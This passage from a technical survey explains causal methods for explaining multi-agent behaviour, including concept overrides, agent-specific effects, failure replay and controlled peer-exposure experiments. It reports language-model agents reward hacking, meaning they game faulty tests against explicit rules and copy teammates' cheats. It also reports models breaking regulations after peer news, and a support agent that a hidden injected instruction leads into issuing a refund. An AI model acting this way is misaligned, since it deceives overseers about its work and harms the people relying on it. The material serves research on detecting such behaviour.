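ĉ = f(o), then π(a | o) = π_act(a | ĉ).

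The first stage turns the observation o into estimates ĉ of named quantities, or concepts, such as a teammate's position. The second stage chooses the action a from those estimates alone. Training minimizes

L = L_RL + λL_C,

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, L_C measures the errors in the estimates, and λ sets how much those errors count.

If A had such a policy, it might first estimate whether the light is on and whether B is entering. Overwriting the estimate of the light would change nothing, but overwriting the estimate of B with "not entering" would make A drive into B. The override doesn't affect the real B, so other agents react only to what A does next.

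Grupen tested these policies in three simulated tasks. In Collaborative Cooking, two agents fetch tomatoes, cook them and deliver soup. Grupen trained ten policies and ran each for 100 episodes with each of five random seeds, while overwriting all of an agent's estimates about its teammate. One kitchen had two sets of ingredients and tools, so agents could succeed together or alone. Under one policy, one agent brought tomatoes while its partner handled the dishes, and the override made their reward collapse. Under another, each agent worked on its own side, and the override did not lower their reward. In a kitchen divided by a counter, where neither agent could reach everything it needed, reward fell to near zero for every policy.

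Grupen then overwrote one estimate at a time in the policies that coordinated. Only overwriting the teammate's orientation, the direction it was facing, made a difference. To check whether unnatural values caused this effect, Grupen recorded the orientation estimates that each agent normally produced and substituted both typical and unusual ones. Reward fell in both cases. When Grupen trained new policies without orientation among the concepts, they came to depend on whether the teammate was holding soup. The original policies therefore did rely on orientation, but this was a convention that arose under one training set-up, and the task did not require it.

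The same method exposes lazy agents, which share in the team's reward without contributing to it and can't be identified from the team's total reward alone. Grupen overwrote an agent's estimates about itself, such as its own position. When both agents were working, reward dropped sharply. When one agent stood still for the whole episode, overwriting its estimates had no effect. In an intermediate case, where one agent did the work but both shared the same space, reward dropped slightly.

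In Capture the Flag, overrides showed that teammates had different roles. One red agent depended on its own flag and one opponent, as a defender would, while its partner depended on both flags and on every other agent. Recordings of play confirmed that the first defended and the second attacked.

In the third task, Clean Up, agents gather apples, which grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river. Overwriting some of agent 1's estimates reduced both agents' rewards because the disrupted agent 1 collided with agent 2. Judged by reward alone, this effect could be mistaken for evidence that the two were cooperating. Recording whether the agent's action changes at the moment of the override avoids this problem. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes such a measurement from a two-against-two game of tag, where setting a concept called Range to 1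 greatly increased how often an agent tried to tag an opponent.

### Limits of overriding concepts

The main limitation is that developers must train the policy in this form from the start. An analyst who replaced an existing network with such a policy would be explaining the replacement rather than the original. The form does not necessarily reduce performance. Grupen's policies matched ordinary ones when λ was 0.5 or less, but when λ was 5 or more, reward fell to zero in every kitchen except the simplest.

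Someone also has to choose the concepts and supply their correct values during training. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for hand-made labels by letting agents learn their own concepts, but people then have to work out what each concept represents. The design also combines all the agents' concepts into a shared summary that affects every agent's choices. Overriding a concept in one agent can therefore directly change what its teammates do, which makes it harder to tell which agent's response the analyst has measured.

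A concept estimate may also contain more information than the concept's name suggests. To test for this, Grupen replaced all the agents' estimates in Clean Up with the true values. If the estimates had contained only the named concepts, reward should not have fallen, but it fell slightly. Overwriting the "orientation" estimate may therefore remove a little other information as well.

Analysts can also overwrite the internal activity of ordinary networks, but they then face the problem of unnatural inputs again, this time inside the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common techniques often push a network into internal states it doesn't normally reach. Some of these states are harmless because they don't affect behaviour. Others activate normally dormant pathways, so the analyst observes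 behaviour that the intervention created. Grant and colleagues reduce the harmful kind by adding a training objective that keeps the altered states closer to natural ones.

Overrides also miss coordination that doesn't depend on observing other agents. Grupen's test is based on the assumption that an agent must use information about its teammate to coordinate with it. But an earlier chapter of the same thesis describes agents that chase an evader without being able to observe each other. They can still coordinate through fixed roles learned in training, with one always approaching from the left and another from the right. Overwriting such an agent's estimates of its teammates would change nothing, so the test would classify it as independent. The agent depends on its partners through co-adaptation in training, and only retraining with different partners would reveal this.

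### Cost, realism and what remains open

| Intervention | What it requires | How realistic it is | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomize an input | control of that input | very, since everyone reacts as usual | whether the effect runs through other agents |
| Override another agent's action | control of that agent, and many combinations | depends on whether the action also occurs naturally | how often the other agent would act this way itself |
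| Overwrite a concept | a policy trained with a bottleneck | estimates may contradict the real scene | what else the concept carries, and learned conventions |
| Delete an agent from a recording | the recording and a model to query | scenes may be unfamiliar, and nobody reacts to the absence | what the real agent would have done |
| Remove an agent and run the scene again | a simulator or test track | others react, but the scene may be unfamiliar | which feature of the removed agent mattered |
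| Replace an agent | a suitable partner | very, if such partners exist | which difference between the partners mattered |

The interventions also differ in how many trials they need. With the original B, which goes against the light in one encounter in ten, an analyst would need about 500 encounters to collect 50 that distinguish A's real rule from the surrogate. With the replacement car, which goes against the light half the time, 100 would be enough. If the analyst could control B directly, every encounter could be informative, so only 50 would be needed.

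Overriding B's action is thus the most efficient and most precise method, but the analyst must already suspect B. A replacement partner can expose a wrong explanation without that suspicion, provided it behaves differently in some way that matters. A varied set of partners makes this more likely, and developers who have tested a policy against varied opponents, as in the MAVIPER experiments, already have such a set. They would only need to record how often the surrogate matches the agent with each partner, in addition to the agent's performance.

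An analyst who has only another company's log can't perform these interventions, but the log may happen to include one. If the maker of car B released a software update halfway through the recording, the analyst can check whether the surrogate fits A equally well before and after. A drop in fidelity after the update would be good evidence against the surrogate, as long as nobody updated A at the same time.

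## Tracing an effect through other agents' responses

Holding another agent's action fixed shows what the explained agent responds to. People also want to know what an agent's action led to, such as a crash, a failed task or a patient's death. They can change the action in a simulation and check whether the outcome changes. But the other agents respond to the changed action, so any difference in outcome depends on their policies as well as the action.

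### A clinician who can overrule an AI

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step an AI suggests a treatment, and a clinician either accepts it or gives a different one. Suppose the AI suggested treatment C and the patient died. Would treatment E have saved the patient?

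The total effect of an action a on an outcome y, compared with a reference action a\*, is

P(Y = y | do(A = a)) − P(Y = y | do(A = a\*)).

Everything after A may change, including the other agents' choices. The counterfactual version is the probability that y would have occurred in one recorded case under a, minus 1 if y did occur in that case or 0 if it didn't.

A large total effect on survival may mean that E is the better treatment, or that the clinician would have rejected E and given a third treatment that works. In the second case, the explanation "the patient died because the AI chose C" attributes to the AI an effect that depends on the clinician's policy.

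A path-specific effect measures the effect of a change along some arrows of the causal graph, with the other arrows blocked. With a single decision, this isolates the clinician's part well. The analyst uses the clinician's response to E but otherwise computes the patient's outcome as if the AI had suggested C.

Over several steps, the same approach can miss the clinician's influence. Suppose treatment lasts two days, and the clinician ignores the AI's suggestions and takes over only when the patient is critical.

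| Scenario | Day 1 treatment | Patient on day 2 | Day 2 treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | C | ill | C | dies |
| The AI suggests E on day 1 | E | critical | D, from the clinician | survives |
| Path-specific calculation | C | ill | C | dies |
| Agent-specific calculation | C | ill | D, from the clinician | survives |

E is the worse treatment, and it helps only because it alarms the clinician into stepping in. Its total effect on survival is 1, but its path-specific effect through the clinician is 0, because the analyst has blocked the arrow from the first treatment to the patient's condition and nothing prompts the clinician to act.

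The agent-specific effect combines actions from two scenarios to make a third. In the first scenario, the AI suggests E and everyone responds. The second is what actually happened. In the third, the AI takes all its recorded actions, but the clinician takes the actions from the first scenario. The agent-specific effect is

P(y in the third scenario | the recorded case) − P(y | the recorded case),

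where the last term is again 1 or 0. In the example it equals 1, provided that D would also have saved the less seriously ill patient.

Leaving the arrow from the treatment to the patient's condition open would also make the path-specific effect positive, but if E is simply the better drug and the clinician never overrules the AI, it would count E's medical benefit as an effect through the clinician. The agent-specific effect is correctly 0 in this case, because the third scenario is identical to what happened.

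The third scenario can be unrealistic. In the example, the clinician gives D to a patient who isn't critical, which this clinician would never do. If D worked only on critical patients, the agent-specific effect would be 0, even though the clinician's response is the only reason E saves anyone. The measure also doesn't divide the total effect into shares for each agent. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave that to future work.

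### Working out what would have happened

To apply these definitions to one recorded case, an analyst has to account for luck. Triantafyllou and colleagues treat every state and action as a function of its causes and a random noise term. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Sample noise values that are consistent with the recorded case.
2. Keep those values, change the AI's action to E, and simulate what follows. Note what the clinician does.
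3. Restore the AI's recorded actions, impose the clinician's actions from step 2, and simulate the outcome.
4. Repeat, and compare the share of runs that end in y with the recorded outcome.

Different noise functions can produce the same data but imply different answers. Suppose that a clinician who sees C accepts it and gives antibiotics half the time, and a clinician who sees E accepts it and uses a ventilator half the time. In the recorded case, the AI suggested C and the clinician gave antibiotics. The noise function determines what the clinician would have done if the AI had suggested E.

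The same random influence may make a clinician reject either suggestion, in which case this clinician would have used the ventilator. Or the influence that leads to antibiotics after C may lead to acceptance after E. Both possibilities fit the data perfectly. Experiments wouldn't show which is correct either, because no clinician can face both suggestions in the same case under the same random influence.

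Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that two assumptions are enough to identify the counterfactual effect. First, the noise terms are independent, which excludes hidden common causes such as the traffic computer at the crossing. Second, the possible values of each variable have a known ranking such that more noise never leads to a lower-ranked value. They call this noise monotonicity:

if u₁ < u₂, then f(causes, u₁) ≤ f(causes, u₂).

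In the example, the ranking "accept, antibiotics, ventilator" implies that the clinician would have used the ventilator. The ranking "antibiotics, accept, ventilator" implies that the clinician would have accepted E.

A ranking is natural for some variables, such as blood pressure, but treatments have no obvious order. Triantafyllou and colleagues also prove that a noise-monotonic model can reproduce the data from any system of this kind, whatever ranking the analyst chooses. The analyst therefore can't tell from the data that a ranking is wrong.

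### How often the effect runs through the other agent

The first experiment simulated six agents moving through a network and trying to spread out evenly over three end points. The simulation's noise functions were known, so the true answers were available. From 500 failed runs, Triantafyllou and colleagues selected 854 alternative actions that would probably have led to success. The estimates stayed fairly accurate when the assumed probability that an agent acts at random was wrong by up to 0.05.

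Using the wrong ranking of actions could cause much larger errors, but exactly reversing the right ranking made little difference because the identification formula gives the same result for a ranking and its reverse.

In the sepsis simulation, the AI and the clinician had learned their policies from slightly different models of the disease, so they sometimes disagreed. A trust setting determined how readily the clinician accepted the AI's suggestions. The researchers looked at cases in which the patient died and selected 9,197 alternative actions by either agent that had a total effect on survival of at least 0.8.

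Even with trust set at 0.6, the effect through the clinician exceeded 0.75 for nearly 40% of the AI's selected actions. In those cases, how the clinician would have responded could account for most of the apparent benefit of a different suggestion. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached 0 when the clinician accepted every suggestion, though the path-specific version remained positive even then.

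The true ranking was unknown in this experiment, but five other randomly chosen sets of rankings gave similar overall patterns. This similarity supports the averages more than the estimate for any one patient. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the measure could show how much a clinician trusts an AI, although their calculation already requires the clinician's policy as an input.

### Re-simulating a traffic scene

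Simulation can also help to explain why an agent acted as it did. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, present a method called CEMA and apply it to self-driving cars. In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right, and the car changes lanes. CEMA explains the lane change in four steps:

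1. Roll the scene back to a moment before the lane change.
2. Simulate 100 continuations in which the other vehicles' destinations and routes vary, and the car plans its own response.
3. Describe each continuation by yes-or-no features, such as "vehicle 1 decelerates".
4. Fit a logistic regression, a simple classifier, that predicts from these features whether the car changes lanes, and rank the features by their weights.

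CEMA also compares the car's expected rewards with and without the lane change. For this scene, the explanation is that changing lanes shortens the journey because the other vehicle is slower and decelerating.

In four scenarios, the causes CEMA selected agreed with explanations that experts had given in earlier work on the car's planner. When Gyevnar and colleagues raised the number of vehicles in the lane-change scene to 20, CEMA still found the main causes among 180 features, most of them irrelevant. The results held with far fewer than 100 simulations and changed little as the team made the predictions of the other vehicles less accurate.

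For the user study, 54 people wrote explanations of the same scenes. A second survey asked 200 people to rate CEMA's explanations and the best of the human ones on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the survey didn't highlight which explanations came from CEMA, the gap was 0.22 points and significant. People who had read explanations reported slightly more trust in self-driving cars. The explanation ratings measure plausibility, so they provide little evidence that the explanations are faithful.

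CEMA's main strength is that the car's real planner runs in every simulation, so nobody has to guess how the car would respond. But the ranking still comes from correlations across simulated scenes. At the crossing, a regression that included B's movement would rank it above the light, but if the analyst left B out of the features, CEMA would select the light.

Less accurate predictions can actually help here. CEMA adds a constant α to the probability of each behaviour and rescales, so that rare behaviours also appear. With the paper's setting of α = 0.1 and two possible behaviours, B's probability of entering when the light is on would fall from 0.9 to

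(0.9 + 0.1) / (1 + 2 × 0.1) = 0.83.

The light would then match A's braking in 83% of simulations, approaching 50% as α grew. This has the same effect as replacing B with a car that ignores the light.

Some features also depend on the car's own behaviour. "Vehicle 1 is slower than us" compares Vehicle 1's speed with the car's, and the car may speed up after it changes lanes. The feature would then be partly a result of the decision it is supposed to explain. CEMA analyses the period before the lane change separately, which avoids the problem for that period but not for the period after the change.

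### When a fitted model supplies the responses

CEMA needs a working simulator. Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, proposes learning one from a record of the agents' interactions. MACIE estimates how much each agent contributed to a team's result. It fits a causal graph and a set of equations to the record, replaces one agent's actions with those of a baseline policy, such as random choice, and uses the fitted model to predict how the other agents and the environment would react. The agent's contribution is

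recorded result − average result with the baseline policy.

MACIE can also compute each agent's Shapley value.

The predicted reactions are the weak point. In the example of the two co-adapted robots, the giver always offers the box from the left, the receiver always reaches left, and every recorded handover succeeds. Suppose a random giver instead offers from the right half the time.

| Receiver's real rule | Success with a random giver | Giver's real contribution |
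|---|---|---|
| Always reach left | 50% | 0.5 |
| Reach for wherever the box is | 100% | 0 |

The record fits both rules. It contains no other reach, so a standard model fitted to it will predict "left" wherever the box is, and MACIE will report a contribution of 0.5. If the receiver really watches the box, that figure is wrong, because the robots only happened to settle on a convention and the team's success did not depend on the giver.

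A fitted model can also underestimate an agent's contribution. Suppose both robots choose their side from a floor marking that the log omits. Their choices always match, so the model could easily treat the giver's choice as the cause of the receiver's. It would then predict that the receiver would still match a giver that chose sides at random, which makes the giver's contribution 0. In reality the receiver follows the marking, so half the handovers would fail and the contribution is 0.5.

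A model fitted to co-adapted play can therefore build the original confounding into the simulation. The resulting explanation looks like the product of an intervention, but nobody has intervened on the real agents. MACIE's confidence intervals don't guard against this, because they come from resampling the same record, and neither does a good fit to that record. Weinberg's models accounted for 62% to 78% of the variation in the data, but this is little evidence of how well they would predict behaviour in situations the agents never produced.

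Weinberg's experiments didn't test this problem, since the agents followed greedy policies with preset skill levels instead of policies they had learned together. In a grid task, replacing the more skilled agent lowered the average result from 7.69 to 2.36, and replacing the other lowered it to 2.82, so the ranking was sensible. Other results are harder to use; for example, the results table gives all three traffic controllers negative contributions, but the discussion describes them as positive.

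Weinberg acknowledges that the attributions depend on the accuracy of the causal model. Weinberg also assumes that no agent is still learning, so even a perfect model would answer only post-policy questions. An analyst who has the other agents' policies can run them instead of relying on the fitted model. If the analyst has only a log, the predicted reactions are most credible for actions that the replaced agent sometimes took at random.

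### Replaying a failed run

Developers of language-model agents can often run the real agents again. A typical failed run leaves a long log of messages and tool calls, and the developer wants to know which step caused the failure.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful action, but the agent committed to it one step earlier, when it decided to refund the order.

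Shah's method keeps every step before step k as recorded, has the same model decide again at step k, and runs the agent from there. Repeating this many times gives the probability of failure after a new decision at step k. If that probability is much lower than in the recorded run, step k mattered.

A fresh decision at step k also leads to fresh decisions at every later step, which makes harmless early steps appear to cause the failure. Suppose a failed run has three steps, and only the second affects the outcome, going wrong 30% of the time. Rerunning from step 1 gives a failure rate of 30%, because step 2 is also rerun. Rerunning from step 2 gives 30% as well, while rerunning from step 3 gives 100%, because the original step 2 is kept. Shah therefore selects the latest step with an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero, which is step 2 in this example, and calls it the point of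 commitment.

With a team, this rule can select an agent that was mostly responding to another. Suppose a planner writes a bad plan, and an executor carries out bad plans 90% of the time and objects to the other 10%. In 20 re-runs from the executor's step, about two would avoid the failure. A bootstrap interval usually can't distinguish two in 20 from none, so the rule would select the planner. In 100 re-runs, about ten would avoid the failure, and the rule would select the executor. The rule's choice therefore depends on the number of re-runs, even when the agents are the same.

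Some failures need two mistakes. In one of Shah's synthetic tests, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, which each does 30% of the time. Starting again from the first step reduces the failure rate from 100% to 9%, and starting from the second reduces it to 30%. These effects of 0.91 and 0.70 add up to more than the total possible reduction of 0.91. The Shapley value instead gives each step

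½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455.

Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. The tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but Shah validated it only on synthetic models of this kind. Shah also notes that each single-step effect is a total effect, so in a team it would include how the other agents respond.

### Corrected steps

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step with a corrected version instead of letting the agent decide again. A language model writes three small corrections for each step, and a step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. The method applies to single agents, so using it on a team would mean extending it.

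It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four benchmarks. The rate was highest for school mathematics problems (52.4%) and lowest for difficult web-search questions (21.9%), where the agent had often failed to find the information it needed.

CausalFlow reruns the later steps only where a program can execute them, as in the coding benchmark. For the two web-search benchmarks, a language model predicts whether the corrected run would succeed, so 181 of the 555 repairs depend on such predictions. When Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each of these two benchmarks by hand, they found precisions of 90.9% and 86.2%.

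The model that writes the corrections is also given the right answer. It is instructed not to use that answer directly, but removing the answer lowered performance on the harder web-search benchmark by 21 percentage points. A correction may therefore succeed because it introduces the answer, even if the original step was reasonable.

A re-run can also succeed by luck if the agent makes its later decisions at random. If an agent would succeed 30% of the time from some point without any correction, the chance that at least one of three re-runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A developer can check for luck by also re-running the agent from that point with the original step in place.

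### Is the replay faithful?

A re-run should start from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how easily it can fail to do so. They saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random, then restored five copies of each snapshot. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added randomness.

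The five copies always behaved identically, which would normally suggest an accurate replay, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers, so every copy restarted from the same wrong position. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

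The final score was the same in every run because the program retried failed tool calls until they worked. A developer who compared only final scores would not have noticed the fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test whether the fault would change a language model's behaviour.

One proposed reporting standard applies to claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Under this standard, researchers should restore a saved state, change only the part of the history blamed for the failure, and let the agent continue. They should also publish a replay certificate, the measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run with an unchanged history.

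To support a claim about one exact run, a restored run must match the original step by step, but a claim about how often something happens requires only that restored and original runs have sufficiently similar distributions of outcomes. Exact matching may be impossible with models that a company hosts on its own servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, none of the four pairs of replies matched. With a model they ran themselves, all 34 repeated calls produced matching replies.

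Shah's method deals with this randomness by repeating each re-run and reporting confidence intervals. Shah also proposes measuring how often replayed actions match the recorded ones, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the paper gives no figure for this match rate. They found no existing replay method that reports one.

The standard also separates what an agent reads from the state of its environment. If an earlier agent damaged a file, correcting the conversation but leaving the file damaged shows only the conversation's direct effect. To find the total effect, the developer has to go back to a point before the damage or repair both the conversation and the file.

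### Replay compared with reading the log

An alternative that takes less computation is to give the log to a language model and ask which step caused the failure. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of language-model agents, Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% for identifying the step, as do Bonagiri and colleagues. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods average around 15% accuracy on logs of ten steps and nearly zero on logs approaching 100.

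One method asks a model to graph how the steps depend on each other, then imagine how correcting different steps would change the outcome. This improved step-level accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. The method doesn't rerun the agents, so the result depends on how well the model can guess what they would have done.

Labels from finished logs can also reflect the design of the test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a safety benchmark that delivers malicious instructions to agents by different routes. Replies from online services carried the instructions in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so their 84.9% share of the unsafe actions does not by itself suggest that agents are especially vulnerable to that route. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference between routes.

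No study seems to have compared executed replay with log reading on the same failures. Shah's evidence comes from synthetic models, and CausalFlow's repair rate measures how often some correction works, not how often the method identifies the step that a benchmark labels as decisive. Comparing 42.7% with 14% therefore doesn't show that replay is three times as accurate.

Who&When defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have reversed the failure. The main argument for replay is that it tests this directly, whereas someone reading the log has to predict the result. The test is still subject to sampling error and imperfect corrections.

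Replay takes much more computation. Testing every step of a 100-step run with 20 re-runs each takes 2,000 partial runs, or about as much computation as 1,000 complete ones. A developer can reduce this by having a log reader propose a few suspect steps and replaying only those. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a tool called DoVer that does this for teams of agents. If the log reader is usually wrong, this approach will often miss the step responsible, because replay can rule out proposed steps but can't find one that nobody proposed.

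## Experiments that assign what language-model agents see of their peers

An experimenter can test how a language-model agent responds to its peers by starting many copies with the same weights, showing each copy a different record of what its peers did, and comparing the results. Because the experimenter decides what each copy sees, the agents can't sort themselves into groups. They also can't co-adapt in training, since their weights stay fixed. This removes the hidden similarities between linked agents that made the studies of Moltbook and Chirper hard to interpret.

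### A faulty test and a shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used this approach in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session in which a model submitted work as one agent. The experiments used six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

The experiments studied reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The rules forbade changing the tests or writing code tailored to their inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Passing the faulty test therefore required cheating, and an honest agent could either submit correct code that failed it or report the fault.

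Agents in teams could also open a file with their teammates' code. In most conditions, this file marked code as "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so code that passed by cheating was marked "accepted". The instructions usually included a sentence explaining the labels.

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

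In the first round, 133 of 408 team members cheated even though the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to the sentence about acceptance. Single agents who received that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. These two groups differ in more than the sentence, but single agents without it had also cheated in only 4 of 60 cases, so the sentence is the likely cause.

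### Exposure that nobody assigned

The gap between 94% and 4% appears to come from teams whose own members filled the record over three rounds. If so, nobody assigned which agents saw a cheat. Teammates worked on the same problem, and some problems may be more tempting to cheat on, which would make an agent and its teammates more likely to cheat.

For example, suppose agents never influence each other, and cheat 60% of the time on half of the problems and 5% of the time on the rest. In teams of four working on the same problem, 53% of agents with a cheating teammate would cheat, compared with 9% of agents without one.

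Other experiments avoided this problem by planting the record. In one, Vaid assigned 78 agents per condition to see between zero and three accepted cheats:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For gpt-5.6-luna, one accepted cheat raised cheating by 52 percentage points, much less than the 90 points in the live teams.

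The same caution applies to Vaid's 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and in some networks the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Vaid assigned the links and the planted agents' positions, but most of the exposure arose during the run, so several things could affect both an agent and its neighbours:

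- **Warnings.** After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated in networks with warnings and 30% in those without. Warnings therefore reduced both an agent's own cheating and its chance of having a cheating neighbour.
- **The problem.** Some networks worked on a second problem, on which none of 3,055 agents cheated, even though each network had a planted cheater. If the comparison includes them, they are nearly all in the group without cheating neighbours and lower its rate.
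- **Time.** Exposure grows from round to round, and so may other pressures to cheat. In a separate experiment with assigned records, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none who saw an empty record.

At most six of the 191 unplanted agents in a network (about 3%) were next to the planted cheater. But in the networks without warnings, 11% of agents on the first problem cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. Most of these early cheaters therefore can't have copied a neighbour.

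A cleaner test would compare the planted cheater's neighbours with other agents in the same network and round, but the 12 networks had at most 72 such neighbours in total. Unlabelled cheats also had a large effect in the planted records, so cheating probably spread between neighbours in the networks. This result doesn't show that the effect in the networks was 42 points.

### Permission or a method

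A teammate's accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed, or by showing it how to cheat. Four results for gpt-5.6-luna help to separate these explanations:

| What the agents saw | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat and no sentence about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| The sentence only | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, without the sentence or labels | 54 of 84 (64%) |
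| The cheat, the sentence and the "accepted" label | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The results come from three experiments, so they are only roughly comparable. Neither an example of how to cheat nor permission from the grader can be the whole explanation. The sentence raised cheating by 38 points without any example, and the cheat raised it by 58 points without any sign of approval.

Changing the label but not the code also reduced copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated.

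Warnings provide further evidence that having a method isn't enough to make agents cheat. After an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated without a warning, but 18 of 84 did so when an honest teammate posted one in the team chat, although they could still copy the code. In a later experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the record had labelled the cheat as accepted.

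The sentence may have worked as an incentive rather than as "permission", because it told agents how the system would score their work. Seeing a teammate's code gives an agent a method and also shows that a teammate broke the rule. An experiment could separate these two effects by telling agents that teammates' cheats were accepted while hiding the code.

Agents can also respond to news of their peers when breaking a rule takes no skill. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose suppliers for a company under an environmental regulation. The cheaper suppliers lacked the required certificate. When the prompt mentioned a small fine and an unlikely audit, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. Adding that a peer company had been fined raised this to 92%. The same addition raised Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 12% to 80%. News that a peer had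 escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two models. The models learned nothing from this news about how to choose a cheaper supplier, so it must have affected them in some other way.

### One set of weights, two descriptions

An analyst who fits a surrogate to gpt-5.6-luna's solo runs could choose the rule "never games the tests", which would match 93% of them. The same rule would match only 4% of team runs in which the record shows one accepted cheat. An analyst who had only those team runs would choose the opposite rule, "games a faulty test", which matches 96% of them but only 7% of the solo runs. The two analysts would therefore disagree about whether the agent cheats, even though they studied the same weights.

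As in the crossing example, each surrogate reflects both the agent's policy and the situations the agent met, which here depended on its teammates and on whoever designed the system. Only an explanation of how the agent responds to exposure fits both sets of runs.

That exposure includes records the agent saw earlier. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. An analyst who logged only the second problem would see agents behave differently in apparently identical situations, and might attribute the difference to their characters.

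When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. So most of the effect depended on the text of the earlier conversation. That text included the agent's own first solution as well as the teammate's, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

Models also differed in how they responded to exposure. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It would have been hard to distinguish from gpt-5.6-luna in solo runs, where gpt-5.6-luna cheated only 7% of the time.

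This doesn't establish a general ranking of developers. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats from teammates' code, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. The two studies shared no commercial models and used different tasks. Hu and colleagues caution that a model may copy little because it fails to recognize or carry out the cheat. That explanation is unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the fault every time.

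### How much agents conform

Conformity experiments address a similar question about ordinary answers. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) first had six current models fill the blank in each of ten sentences 100 times. Each model then chose between candidate words, either alone or after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

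When both words were among a model's own common answers, one participant made it choose the less popular word 22 percentage points more often on average, and ten participants made it do so 49 points more often. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the model had never written the suggested word, the average increase was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite and zero if its meaning was very different. A model's "conformity" therefore depends on the question, so an analyst can't apply a figure measured on one question to another.

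An agent's response to additional peers is often far from linear. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini could change when a minority did. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found that a small model's probability of accepting a weather forecast followed an S-shaped curve as more peers endorsed it. The model needed three expert peers to accept a plausible forecast, but more than nine unreliable ones.

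These thresholds may explain why two studies disagree about the effect of network structure. In simulations by Banerjee and Moghaddas, a belief reached 67% of agents in clustered networks, where neighbours tend to share neighbours, and 43% in random ones. Vaid found slightly more cheating in random networks (34%, compared with 26% in clustered ones), though the experiment had little power to detect a difference. Clustering helps something spread when agents need to hear it from several neighbours, but in Vaid's teams a single cheat was often enough.

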